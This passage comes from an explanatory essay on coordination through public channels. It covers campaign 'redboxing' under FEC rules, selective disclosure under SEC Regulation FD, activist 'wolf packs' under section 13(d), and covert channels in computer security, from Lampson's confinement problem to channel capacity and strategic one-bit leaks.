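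Another is material involvement, in which the candidate helps decide an advertisement's content, audience, medium or timing. A third is a substantial discussion, in which the spender learns about the candidate's plans or needs. If Tester's staff had telephoned VoteVets and read out the redbox, the call would very likely have met at least one of these standards. But material involvement and substantial discussion both have a safe harbour that exempts information the spender got from a publicly available source, and the FEC's examples of such sources include a candidate's website. By posting the list of votes, the campaign gave the groups the same information and stayed within the exemption.

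That leaves the request or suggestion standard. The FEC made clear in 2006 that the safe harbour doesn't cover it, so a candidate who privately asks a super PAC for an advertisement is still subject to the rule even if the script came from his website. However, the FEC said in 2003 that a request on a web page open to the general public doesn't meet the standard, because it is addressed to the general public. On that reading, the Tester advertisement was independent. If a redbox instead counts as a request to super PACs in particular, the advertisement was an illegal contribution.

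The test also depends on facts that outsiders can rarely establish. VoteVets campaigns on veterans' issues, so it might have attacked Rosendale's record unprompted, and anyone could look up his votes. Still, the advertisement covered every vote in the redbox and appeared within a week, so a coincidence seems unlikely.

### How many candidates do it, and who follows the instructions?

A study by Gabriel Foy-Sutherland and Saurav Ghosh in the *Election Law Journal* (2024) found that more than 200 candidates for federal office used redboxes in the 2022 midterm elections, and that they often benefited from hundreds of times as much super PAC spending as candidates without redboxes. Ghosh summarizes the study in Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Need to Know that “Redboxing” Remains a Widespread Problem*.

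The count is more informative than the comparison of spending, because super PACs put their money into close races, where candidates also have the most reason to post a redbox. A candidate who is certain to win may have no redbox and attract almost no outside spending, so the spending ratio could be very large even if no super PAC had ever read a redbox. Ghosh describes the relationship as a correlation. He directs the Campaign Legal Center's work on federal campaign finance reform, so he is not neutral in the dispute.

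Individual advertisements provide better evidence that super PACs follow the instructions. On 19 September 2020, the Republicans' House campaign committee posted an attack on Debbie Mucarsel-Powell, a Democratic congresswoman, over her husband's alleged links to a Ukrainian oligarch. It added news stories and a folder of video clips, with notes on where to find the useful shots. Within five days, the super PAC Congressional Leadership Fund was running an advertisement on the subject, and Sharma found that it used footage from the folder. Two groups working independently are much less likely to choose the same clips than the same theme.

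Super PACs don't entirely deny reading these pages. A spokesman for one Republican group acknowledged that the party's site had given it messages to test in polls, but said the group based its advertising mainly on the polling. His counterpart at the Democratic Senate Majority PAC said his group considered what campaigns were saying along with polls, news coverage and much else. If both were being candid, their groups use redboxes more as advice than as orders.

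In August 2026 the news outlet NOTUS examined the campaign websites in the closest House and Senate races. *Democrats Embrace ‘Redboxing’ Loophole in Hot Congressional Races* reports that more than a dozen Democratic candidates were redboxing, but only one or a few Republicans. But the Republican House committee had its own page, which asked for television, streaming and mail advertising in an Ohio district and named three counties to concentrate on.

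James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, wanted voters to hear that he supported capping insulin costs and importing affordable drugs from Canada, and that he opposed "puppet politicians". His web page listed voters around San Antonio, Austin and Harlingen-McAllen as the most important to reach. A super PAC called Lone Star Rising spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on an advertisement that covered all three themes and used the phrase "puppet politicians". It ran the advertisement in those three areas, but also in several others, including Dallas and Houston.

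In New Hampshire, Maura Sullivan's campaign used its page to ask that any ad name her within the first five seconds. An ad by the super PAC VoteVets took 11 seconds to mention her, but it included her time as a waitress, her service in Iraq and the phrase "new generation of leadership", all of which were on the page. VoteVets could have found most of this in her speeches, so the match doesn't prove that it followed the redbox.

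Five Democratic candidates took down their redboxes after NOTUS asked about them, but none explained why. They may have worried more about how the pages would look to voters than about federal regulators, since the FEC didn't have enough commissioners to make binding decisions. One of the five, Randy Villegas in California, replaced his page with a link to the Democratic House committee's redbox for his race. That page listed ZIP codes for digital advertising, so a super PAC could still find out how to help him.

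The FEC has rarely acted on coordination, even when it had enough members to do so. In 2014 the Republican House committee used two Twitter accounts to post polling results from 51 races as strings of letters and numbers. According to Sharma, the committee and two allied groups made 13 independent expenditures in response. The FEC's lawyers compared this to a dead drop, a hidden place where spies leave messages for each other, and recommended enforcement.

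The case closed without a penalty. By the Campaign Legal Center's count in November 2023, the FEC had not penalized any campaign or outside group for an illegally coordinated communication since 2010. The agency did collect $187,500 from a corporation in 2021 for a coordinated expenditure, but the facts in that case came from a Justice Department investigation.

### Is a redbox an illegal request?

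Sharma thinks a redbox is a request to super PACs and that the FEC's 2003 explanation therefore doesn't protect it. Voters can read the page, but they don't know that a red box and a few stock phrases amount to a request for an advertisement. They have no use for B-roll or for advice on which age groups to mail. The Supreme Court has accepted that a request can be as indirect as a wink or a nod, and in 2005 a federal appeals court rejected a related FEC rule that would have covered only explicit requests for money.

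The placement of some redboxes supports her claim. Scott Singer, a Republican candidate in Florida, hid the link to his redbox in a thin line at the bottom of his website. The Democratic House committee told NOTUS that its own messages were intended for the general public, but a list of ZIP codes seems to be of little use to most people.

Tester's page is only partly comparable to the 2014 tweets. The FEC's lawyers argued that the polling data in the tweets wasn't really public, because outsiders couldn't reasonably find or understand it. Anyone who opened Tester's page could understand the claim that Rosendale had voted against veterans, and some voters may have found it useful. The page's intended audience was hidden, however, and a regulator would have to judge who that was from the wording and the circumstances.

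An advertisement can count as coordinated even if the campaign and the super PAC never agreed on anything, because Congress told the FEC in 2002 not to require an agreement. A request from one side is enough if the other side makes the advertisement because of it. People who defend redboxing also point to the lack of an agreement, but that is a weak defence here. It can be a good one in an antitrust case, as the baggage fee lawsuit against Delta and AirTran showed.

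But the lack of an agreement may matter constitutionally. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, argues that the government can restrict coordination only where it gives a donor and a candidate the chance to trade money for a favour, as a meeting between them does. A candidate who posts a wish list for anyone to read, he says, isn't negotiating with a particular donor. Sharma replies that a redbox can still form half of an unspoken bargain, because the candidate has asked for help and knows who provided it. That seems plausible, but a candidate can also see who helped him by running an independent advertisement, and the Court has already accepted that risk.

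Sean Cooksey, a former Republican commissioner at the FEC, told NOTUS that redboxing is legal and that criticism of it is "pearl-clutching". In 2022 he and his colleagues, including the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, dismissed a complaint about alleged coordination through social media. Ghosh responds that the law contains no explicit exception for coordination on a public platform. His point about the statute is fair, but a candidate who relied on the FEC's published explanation would have a strong defence.

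Bailey mainly examines proposals to tighten the current rules by adding common redboxing tactics to the definition of coordination and by making the accused prove that they acted independently. Sharma has suggested something close to both changes. Bailey argues that they raise serious First Amendment problems, because the Supreme Court gives special protection to what candidates say. In *Buckley*, it struck down limits on how much of their own money candidates could spend, so that voters could hear them fully.

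He also thinks that such rules wouldn't work for long. Campaign law has tried lists of words before. Before 2002, an advertisement mostly escaped federal limits if it avoided words that openly called for a candidate's election or defeat, and groups simply learned to leave those words out. Campaigns could drop "voters need to know" just as easily. A rule that looked at the purpose of a page would be harder to evade in this way, but a candidate would find it harder to know in advance what he was allowed to post. (The phrase "request or suggestion" is not itself too vague, the Supreme Court decided in 2003, because people commonly understand the words.)

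Outside groups can also use public websites to send messages to candidates, which Bailey calls "reverse redboxing". Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting Ron DeSantis for president, began with $82.5 million that DeSantis had raised as governor of Florida. In 2023 its consultants posted debate advice for him on their own website, telling him to "take a sledgehammer" to a rival, Vivek Ramaswamy, and to attack Joe Biden and the media three to five times. A rule about candidates' websites wouldn't cover a page like this, because the candidate posted nothing on it.

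### Maine's answer

Maine looks at how specific the instructions are. On 24 April 2026, a lawyer named James Kilbreth complained about the website of Nirav Shah, a Democratic candidate for governor. Shah's lawyer responded that two of Shah's rivals, Troy Jackson and Hannah Pingree, had done the same, and asked the state's ethics commission to include them in any investigation. He also argued that redboxing was legal in Maine and that a decision against it would make the commission police the political content of websites.

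In *Complaints against Democratic Gubernatorial Candidates on Redboxing* (2026), Wayne, the commission's executive director, set out the staff's view. In Maine, as under federal law, spending that a candidate suggests counts as a contribution to that candidate. A group may give a candidate for governor only $2,075 per election. Jackson's page said that voters should see a "robust" paid communications campaign. Pingree's had said that communications should start as soon as possible "with a digital and mail plan". The staff invited the candidates to explain what purpose such text served other than suggesting spending, and had trouble thinking of one themselves.

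The staff still recommended guidance instead of an investigation. In their view, posting a redbox doesn't break Maine law until someone spends too much money because of it. The complaint against Shah hadn't identified any such spending, the one against Jackson hadn't sufficiently connected his page to a PAC's advertisements, and Pingree had already taken hers down. They also thought campaign consultants might honestly have believed redboxing was safe because it was so common in federal races.

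On 27 May the Maine Ethics Commission adopted its *Advisory Statement on Redboxing* (2026). In the staff's draft, redboxes "may be interpreted" as suggestions to spend money, depending on the circumstances. Under the firmer final version, the commission will generally treat a redbox as a request or suggestion. If a PAC runs the advertising in response, the candidate has probably received a contribution, even if the two never communicated privately.

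The statement defines redboxing as posting specific instructions for advertising that the campaign thinks would help. These often include a time frame, a target audience or media market, a medium and a message. Candidates may still ask for support in general terms and publish photographs, press releases and their positions, even if they expect outside groups to use them.

Maine's rule would probably be difficult to apply to Tester's page. His campaign posted a message with supporting documents, but Sharma doesn't mention a target audience or a time frame in describing it. A candidate could argue that he had only published his opponent's voting record. Talarico's page, which lists media markets, would be a much easier case. Candidates can therefore follow the rule and still tell super PACs what to talk about, but they will find it harder to tell them where, when and to whom.

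It is harder to prove that a PAC acted because of the redbox. A PAC can add a few cities to the candidate's list, as Lone Star Rising did in Texas, or wait a week and commission a poll. A candidate, meanwhile, may worry about being held responsible for an advertisement that a PAC had planned before he posted anything. The dates on web pages and advertising orders can help settle both kinds of case, but not always. On the same day in October 2018, Rosendale added the National Rifle Association's complaints about Tester to his redbox and the association ordered $93,000 of radio advertisements against Tester. That July, Rosendale had said in a leaked recording that the association's chief political strategist had told him it would enter the race. Because of that private contact, the order of events on that October day doesn't show who was following whom.

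Some cities have also adopted laws against redboxing, according to the Campaign Legal Center. In *Voters Need to Know About New Legislation to Prevent “Redboxing” in Campaigns*, the center supports a federal bill as well.

### Where private coordination is allowed

On 30 June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court removed the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court overruled its 2001 decision and held that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official favours, or the appearance of it. The Court thought that limits on contributions to candidates, disclosure, and the ban on contributing through an intermediary were enough to deal with evasion.

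A party and its candidate can now plan an advertisement together by phone, without a redbox, and the party can pay for all of it. But super PACs can accept gifts of unlimited size and parties can't, and the ruling didn't give super PACs the same freedom to coordinate. A candidate who wants a super PAC's money still has to avoid asking for it privately. That probably explains why NOTUS found redboxes on both parties' House committee sites in August, several weeks after the ruling.

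The ruling could also make redboxing harder to restrict, because Smith's argument about public posts is stronger if only the exchange of money for favours counts as corruption. But the Court relied on the limits on gifts to candidates when it struck down the limits on parties, and those gift limits achieve little if a candidate can order the same help from a super PAC.

Outside groups can coordinate with candidates more freely on canvassing than on advertising. In a 2024 advisory opinion, the FEC concluded that a state-registered committee's planned canvassing didn't count as a coordinated communication or a coordinated expenditure. Sharing the data it collected with a federal candidate for less than the market price would still be a contribution. The Campaign Legal Center sued the FEC on 6 May 2026 to have the opinion set aside, arguing that it lets candidates hand over a large part of their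 campaigns to groups that can take unlimited money and don't have to report it under federal law. The case was still at the complaint stage when Garr (2026) described it later that month in *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC (26-1559) seeks to vacate Advisory Opinion 2024-01*. Until a court sets the opinion aside, candidates can discuss canvassing directly with the same kind of group that they would have to reach through a redbox to get a television advertisement.

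## What happens when securities law makes public disclosure the remedy?

A candidate can get around the rules on coordination by requesting advertising on a website instead of by phone, but a company that moves an earnings warning from a phone call to a press release is complying with US securities law. The SEC adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") in August 2000 to give investors equal access to information, and a public message does that. The rule has had more trouble with private communication, because executives may still meet investors privately.

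### What Regulation FD requires

The rule covers most publicly traded American companies, and the senior officials and investor relations staff who speak for them. If one of these people gives material information to an analyst, a fund manager or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must also make it public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and within about a day if it was accidental. The company may still share the information privately with its lawyers and with anyone who agrees to keep it secret.

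Insider trading law had left room for executives to tip analysts. As Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025) explain in *Managers’ Private Communications with Analysts*, the Supreme Court had ruled that an analyst who received secret information from an insider was liable only if the insider had breached a duty by passing it on. An executive who warned a friendly analyst about weak sales could therefore often say he was doing his job.

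Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. The SEC listed seven kinds of information that are more likely to qualify, including news about earnings and mergers, but it set no threshold. Regulation FD therefore restricts what executives can say in private meetings. An executive can spend an hour alone with a fund manager as long as he says nothing material, but he has to judge what is material as he talks.

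### The meetings that continued

*What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) cites a 2009 survey which found that 97 percent of chief executives of listed companies met investors privately. Outsiders rarely learn who attended such meetings, but Solomon and Soltes obtained the complete meeting records of one mid-sized company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The records covered more than 900 meetings between its senior managers and 340 institutional investors over six years.

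The researchers compared the meetings with the investors' trades. Investors who had met management in a given quarter tended to trade in the same direction as each other, and their trades predicted the share price. When they increased their holdings by one standard deviation more than usual, the shares returned an extra 4.2 percent over the following month. This figure measures how well the attendees' purchases predicted returns, not how much they profited from attending a meeting.

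The same investors' trades predicted nothing in quarters when they hadn't met management, so the results probably don't just reflect skilled investors asking for more meetings and trading better whatever they hear. Investors may also have asked for meetings when they already knew something, which is harder to rule out. Solomon and Soltes therefore looked separately at meetings held at conferences, whose dates the investors didn't choose, and found similar results. Investors could still have decided to attend a conference because they had a promising idea to check.

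Only hedge funds traded better after the meetings, while pension funds and investment advisers didn't. If managers had been revealing a coming takeover, nearly everyone in the room could have profited, so the managers were probably revealing something less obvious. The managers said they were cautious about what they disclosed and that the company's general counsel sat in on the meetings.

Investors can combine small facts into a valuable conclusion. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Suppose a fund has counted customers outside a bakery chain's shops and thinks sales have risen by a tenth. The fund's manager asks the chain's finance chief whether the shops have been hiring weekend staff, and she says yes. Her answer would mean little to most people, but it gives him the confidence to buy shares. Regulation FD permits her to tell him this because the answer isn't material by itself.

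All of this evidence comes from one company, which was willing to share its records with researchers and tried to grant every investor's request for a meeting. Other companies might reveal more if they are less careful, or less if they meet fewer investors. The records also don't show what anyone said.

Experiments give a better idea of how executives choose what to say. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Reg FD's Dilemma*, Asay, Clor-Proell and Durney describe two they ran with 273 investor relations officers. The officers told preferred investors more than they told other investors, even though both groups asked the same questions and the officers thought them equally knowledgeable. The SEC advises companies to consider before a meeting which information is material. When the researchers prompted officers to do this, the gap stayed the same or grew.

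### What happened when the SEC lost in court

The SEC sued Siebel Systems, a software company, over what one of its executives had told investors in private meetings. The agency argued that his remarks contrasted with the company's public statements and so revealed something new. On 1 September 2005 a federal judge dismissed the case, finding that the SEC had read too much into small differences in wording. It was the first time the agency had to defend its use of Regulation FD in court.

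Ali and colleagues used the ruling to study what executives do when they have less reason to fear the rule. They couldn't listen to private meetings, so they measured how far share prices moved, up or down, when analysts published forecasts and recommendations. An analyst who learns more in private can put more news into a report, which should then move the price further.

In the year after the ruling, analysts' reports moved prices by 0.09 percentage points a day more than in the year before. That increase was about an eighth of the effect of the companies' own public announcements, which moved prices by 0.76 percent.

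Prices might have become more sensitive for some other reason, so the researchers repeated the test with two false dates, 1 January 2005 and 1 May 2006, and found no significant change at either. They also looked at foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States but which are exempt from Regulation FD. Prices did not become significantly more sensitive to reports on those companies, and the difference between them and American companies was significant.

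The increase was larger when an analyst mentioned a recent meeting with management, and smaller for companies that regularly published information. The leaked information seems to have been mostly good news. Executives have a reason to keep good news private, because shareholders can sue a company over an optimistic public statement that turns out to be wrong. But another study of the ruling, by Allee and colleagues (2022), found signs that executives were leaking bad news to institutions that trade frequently, so executives may have told different audiences different things.

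The effect lasted for about four years. It faded after the SEC brought its first new Regulation FD case in 2009.

### Enforcement and design

The core of Regulation FD stayed the same in those years, while selective disclosure apparently rose and then fell. After the ruling, Ali and colleagues found no significant difference in selective disclosure from the period before the rule existed. That suggests it was mainly the threat of a penalty that had limited the practice. Lawyers the researchers surveyed and interviewed also thought the ruling had made executives less worried about what they said in private.

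The evidence for the recovery is weaker than the evidence for the increase, because the financial crisis happened in the same years and changed how prices respond to all kinds of news. It is also hard to separate the effects of enforcement from those of the rule's design. The vagueness of "material" had made the Siebel case difficult to win, whereas a ban on private meetings would have required proof only that a meeting took place.

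Even strict enforcement wouldn't stop hedge funds from assembling mosaics, because executives who give them harmless fragments are obeying the rule. The SEC could stop this only by changing what the rule covers.

The SEC has never brought many cases over selective disclosure. Solomon and Soltes counted five enforcement actions over private meetings between 2000 and 2010, two of them against Siebel. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC started far fewer cases about company reporting and disclosure, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Fewer cases, higher stakes* (2026). Its leaders have since named accounting fraud, insider trading and market manipulation among their priorities, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), but they haven't named selective disclosure. If executives respond as they did after 2005, they may be telling favoured investors more again.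 The SEC doesn't appear to have amended Regulation FD in 2026.

### Investors who hunt in a pack

Disclosure is also the remedy when investors act together. Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1968, anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must publicly report the purchase, its purpose and where the money came from. If several investors act as a group, the law treats them as a single owner of their combined shares. Five funds that each own 4 percent therefore have to file this report, called a Schedule 13D, only if they act together.

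The law allows the funds to cooperate, but they often have good reasons to avoid filing. The share price usually rises when an activist campaign becomes public, which makes further purchases more expensive. The company's directors may also adopt a poison pill, which dilutes the holdings of anyone who buys more than a set amount.

Some hedge funds therefore run parallel campaigns while taking care not to become a group. In *The Conscious Parallelism of Wolf Packs*, Tevlin (2016) describes how such a "wolf pack" usually forms. A lead fund buys a large stake and tips off others, generally in private, and they buy smaller stakes. The followers don't have to promise anything, because the leader can predict what they will do without asking. They expect to profit when the campaign becomes public, and they will probably vote for the leader's plan because it would make their shares more valuable.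 In 2014 a pack led by Jana Partners held less than 20 percent of the shares in the pet shop chain PetSmart, but pushed it into a sale and made a return of almost 40 percent.

Other shareholders may badly underestimate a pack's stake if only its leader files. *Unpacking Wolf Packs* (2016), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, gives the example of a fight over the bookseller Barnes & Noble. The lead investor held 18.7 percent of the shares, and the whole pack held 36.14 percent. Anyone who looked only at the leader's stake would have thought the leader needed the support of another 31 percent to win a vote, when it needed less than 14 percent beyond the pack's own shares.

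American courts have made it hard to prove that a pack of funds is a group. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that investment firms hadn't formed a group by discussing their purchases of a property company's shares. In 2011 the same court said that finding a group requires specific evidence. So funds may talk to each other about a company, and they risk being treated as a group only when they seem to have agreed on something.

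### Discussion and tipping

In 2022 the SEC proposed to remove the reference to an agreement from its rule on groups. It also proposed that if a fund told others about a report it was going to file, intending that they buy shares, and they bought because of the tip, all of them would have become a group. The tipping proposal covered only information that wasn't yet public, so it wouldn't have applied to a fund that announced its plans on television.

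According to the SEC's final release in the Federal Register (2023), many investors objected because they feared that ordinary conversations between shareholders could later count as evidence of a group. Some argued that the change would exceed the SEC's powers or burden free speech. One asked the SEC to consider whether people could form a group through message boards or media interviews. Supporters replied that the proposal only followed the words of the statute, which refers to investors who "act as" a group and doesn't mention an agreement.

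The SEC kept the old wording of the rule and published guidance instead. Under the guidance, investors can form a group without an express agreement, depending on the circumstances. Discussion between a shareholder and an activist isn't enough "alone and without more", and neither is similar behavior by two investors. But a fund may have formed a group with investors it tipped if it intended them to buy and they bought as a direct result. The guidance on tipping is therefore close to the abandoned proposal, though less definite.

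In its *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026), the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research body whose members come largely from finance, law and universities, complains that nobody knows what the "more" is. It fears that if a mutual fund manager discusses a company with an activist, and both later buy its shares for their own reasons, the purchases could be treated as evidence that they are a group. The committee wants the SEC to recognise a group only if there is documented evidence of a meeting of minds. That would give investors more certainty, but a lead fund that tips its allies by phone would leave no such evidence.

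A large passive investor has a lot to lose from accidentally joining a group with an activist. An investor that isn't trying to influence control of a company can report its stake on a shorter form, Schedule 13G, but it loses that right if it belongs to such a group. Separate guidance from SEC staff in February 2025 made it riskier for passive investors to press managers for changes. Some investors then cancelled meetings or attended in "listen-only" mode, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Updates Schedule 13G Interpretive Guidance Addressing Routine Shareholder Engagement* (2026).

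An investor who only listens still learns what the activist plans to do, and can buy or vote accordingly. But the activist learns much less about how much support it has. An activist that would lose a lot from a failed fight is then in the same position as Ada when she doesn't know whether Ben will open his café.

SEC staff relaxed their position in several steps in 2026. In September they said that a passive investor may share its views with someone seeking shareholders' votes, and explain how those views could affect its own vote, without losing the short form for that reason alone. Freedman, Mantel and Astore (2026), lawyers who describe the change in *SEC Issues New Guidance Clarifying Ability of Schedule 13G Filers to Engage*, expect both investors and companies to welcome it.

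Another answer, in a list that the SEC first posted in 2017 and updated on 17 November 2026, covers investors who buy new shares from a company. They can negotiate the terms together, even through a shared lawyer, without that alone making them a group, if each decides independently whether to take part and signs for itself. But large shareholders do form a group, according to the same list, if they jointly hire an adviser to talk a company out of selling new shares. Both sets of investors cooperate openly, so the distinction seems to be whether they are negotiating a purchase or using shares they already hold to try to change the company's plans.

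Shareholders who own more than $5 million of a company's shares must file a public notice with the SEC when they campaign for votes in certain ways. Smaller shareholders used to be able to file one voluntarily, but the SEC staff have meanwhile started objecting to these voluntary notices, according to Goodwin's *SEC Staff Reverses Position on Voluntary Notices of Exempt Solicitation*. A small shareholder can still publish an open letter elsewhere, though other investors may be less likely to see it.

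### Would antitrust's tests work better?

Tevlin wants courts to decide whether a wolf pack is a group the way they decide whether competitors have fixed prices. A plaintiff would first have to show conscious parallelism, meaning that the funds acted similarly while aware of each other. The plaintiff would then need further evidence of an agreement, known in antitrust law as "plus factors". Tevlin's plus factors include having an opportunity to conspire, sharing price information, signalling, and discussing how to stay below the limit that triggers a poison pill.

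Courts already know these tests, and cases in both bodies of law have depended on whether the parties agreed. Judges now give different weight to similar evidence about investors without explaining why, so a common list would probably make their decisions more predictable.

But parallel behaviour gives a court weaker evidence of coordination among investors than among competitors. Delta expected its bag fee to be profitable only if AirTran matched it, whereas a fund that expects an activist campaign to raise a share price can profit by buying even if no other fund follows the activist. Many funds may therefore buy the same shares without any understanding between them.

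The timing of a purchase may be more revealing. A fund that buys after the leader files its report could have read it, but one that buys heavily a few days earlier may have had a tip. Studies cited in *Unpacking Wolf Packs* found that target companies' share prices move differently from the market in the ten to twenty days before an activist discloses its stake. The activist's own purchases could explain part of that, so a court would still need trading records and phone logs for particular funds.

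A broad test also risks treating loose allies as a bloc. In 2014 a Delaware court allowed the auction house Sotheby's to keep a poison pill aimed at activist funds, partly because three of them might act together through conscious parallelism. But one of the three, Trian, had already sold its shares a month after Sotheby's adopted the pill, and another, Marcato, cared more about getting a cash payout from the company than about changing its management.

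*Unpacking Wolf Packs* proposes that activists who together own 5 percent of a company's shares should have to name the other investors they have told about a planned fight for votes. Investors could still talk privately, but the public would know who had been told. Courts wouldn't have to infer from trades who belonged to the group, though the SEC would need some way to catch funds that left out a name.

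### When competitors are in the audience

Regulation FD makes it safer for an executive to answer an analyst's question on an open earnings call than in a private meeting. AirTran's chief executive said in answer to a question on an open call, where Delta could hear him, that he would strongly consider matching Delta's bag fee. If he had told one analyst this in private, he might have broken Regulation FD, assuming the answer was material.

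Regulation FD and antitrust law don't strictly contradict each other, because he could have declined to answer. Regulation FD doesn't oblige a company to reveal its plans. It requires the company to tell everyone if it tells favoured investors. A company that followed guidance like Harrington's could therefore obey both laws. (Regulation FD generally doesn't cover a private call to a competitor, since it is concerned with people who trade shares. Antitrust law deals with that call.)

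But executives are under pressure to answer analysts' questions, and Regulation FD leaves them fewer ways to do so privately. This helps keep open calls central to how companies talk to the market.

Proposals to make investor meetings fairer could widen the audience further. Asay and colleagues suggest that the SEC could require companies to webcast all of them, which some already do voluntarily. The company Solomon and Soltes studied held about 150 private meetings a year, while a company typically holds four earnings calls. Small investors would gain a great deal from hearing these meetings. Competitors could listen too, and would hear executives answer much more detailed questions than they have time for on an earnings call, though competition authorities would get recordings to search.

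Companies could also hold fewer open calls. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let them report results every six months instead of every three. Atkins (2026), the SEC's chairman, noted in his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* that the change wouldn't affect how often they hold earnings calls, which companies decide themselves. If companies did cut back, their rivals would have fewer chances to hear them discuss prices and capacity. Small investors would hear less too, while a hedge fund could still ask for a meeting.

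## How little information is enough for coordination?

The fund manager who asked whether a bakery chain had been hiring weekend staff got a one-word answer, which gave him the confidence to buy shares. A rule that limits what a channel can carry has to account for messages that short. Computer scientists have studied such limits since the 1970s, because people often need to run programs they don't trust on data they want to keep secret.

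### A bill that gives away a secret

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can stop a program from passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Suppose a company uses an outside firm's program to prepare its tax return. The program has to read the company's accounts, but the firm shouldn't learn their contents. The company can stop the program from sending messages or leaving files where the firm could find them, but the firm still needs a copy of the bill to collect its fee. If the program can charge anything from $100.00 to $199.99, it has 10,000 amounts to choose from, and it could use an odd number of cents to signal that the company is nearly bankrupt.

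The company would see only a plausible bill. Lampson notes that customers can use wrong results as evidence but will generally see no sign that their data has leaked.

The bill is like the price in the baker's window, because the parties can't do business without it. Programs can also leak data through side effects, such as how heavily they load a shared computer. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in even a moderately complex system.

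Isolating the program completely would solve the problem, but Lampson thought this impractical. For the bill, he suggested that the customer work out the amount from published rates, while the service keeps the right to refuse the job. Businesses already do something similar with purchase orders. Since the program no longer chooses the amount, it can't use it to send a message. Where this kind of control is too burdensome, a customer who can accept some leakage can limit the channel's capacity instead.

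### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A message that can take N forms carries at most log₂ N bits, so two forms give up to one bit and eight give up to three. The 10,000 possible bills give up to about 13 bits. Capacity is the most information a channel can carry, per message or per second, with the best possible code. Residual capacity is the capacity that remains after someone restricts the channel.

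In the spectrum auctions, choosing from a menu of nine bids conveyed much less information than the three digits that bidders had chosen freely and used to name a market.

| Choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Last three digits of a bid | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| One of the 493 markets | 493 | 8.9 |
| One bid from the menu | 9 | 3.2 |
| Two bids from the menu | 81 | 6.3 |
| Three bids from the menu | 729 | 9.5 |

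A bidder needs at least three menu bids to identify a market. The menu therefore made such a message harder to send, but not impossible.

Sending a code costs much more through the menu than through the last three digits, which add at most $999 to a bid. Each option on the menu is higher than the one before by about 10 percent of the minimum bid, so if the minimum is $300,000, the highest option is $540,000. A bidder who needed the middle option on three such licences would bid $360,000 more than the minimum, and would have to pay it if nobody outbid him. The FCC also limited withdrawals. Before that, as Cramton and Schwartz describe, a bidder could withdraw a code bid once his rival had seen it.

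The rival would also have to know how to read the three bids. The FCC had numbered the markets, so bidders could easily tell that a bid ending in 378 referred to market 378. But nobody had published a code for combinations of menu options, and bidders weren't allowed to agree on one in private.

The menu restricted only the amount of a bid. In the 2008 auction, most licences had a single acceptable bid in each round, according to Bajari and Yeo, so the amount bid on those licences carried no information. Bidders could still choose which of 1,099 licences to bid on, and a free choice among them could carry up to 10.1 bits, slightly more than the three digits had. Budgets and the FCC's rules on who may bid narrow this choice, but an auction can't remove it entirely.

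A retaliatory bid without a code needs far fewer than 10 bits. If two companies are fighting over a single licence, the target already knows which one the bid is about. It learns only whether the rival made the bid, which is at most one bit. If they were fighting over eight licences, naming one would take another three bits. When Cramton and Schwartz searched for retaliation between companies competing in several markets at once, they didn't count a bid that contained no market number, because they considered its purpose unclear.

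### Short secrets

The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers adopted Lampson's idea of limiting capacity. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classified leaks of more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It described leaks of less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. *SC-31*, a security control from the US standards agency NIST, also calls for developers to estimate the maximum rate at which covert channels could leak.

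A low transmission rate doesn't protect a short secret for long. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* gives the example of a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes at one bit per second.

Capacity can also mislead because it is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, imagine a channel on which the first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Its capacity is zero, but it delivers the first four bits in 15 units. They propose that designers also decide how long a message they can tolerate, how quickly it may arrive and how accurate it may be. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes from systems that fail only if information keeps escaping at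 a high rate.

The damage also depends on what the attacker wants. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a system with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program reveals one user's password, so 10 bits leak. An attacker who needs all 1,000 passwords still has practically no chance of guessing the rest. But an attacker who needs any one account had a 1 in 1,024 chance before the leak and is now certain to get in.

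### One well-chosen bit

Schroeder de Witt (June 2026) argued in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting capacity protects the customer much less when the program and its owner are strategic, meaning that they can reason about each other and choose their messages accordingly.

He first makes Lampson's problem harder. The program is now too complicated for the customer to calculate the bill, so the customer can only check that the amount looks plausible. All that remains is an upper limit on the information that can leak, equal to the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of bills.

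Suppose the tax program can send only one bit, while the company's accounts contain a million. A bit picked at random from the accounts would almost certainly be useless to the program's owner. But a strategic program and its owner may both realise that the most valuable thing to know is whether the company is about to go bankrupt. If that question is a focal point for them, they don't need to use the channel to agree on it, so the program only has to send the answer, which takes one bit.

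Schroeder de Witt doesn't dispute the limit on information, but argues that a designer can't conclude from it that the harm will be small. In many real decisions, a lot depends on a single fact, such as whether someone has a particular illness or is likely to default on a loan.

Delta's bag fee gives an idea of how much a small amount of information can be worth. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no question, called its entropy, is

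H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

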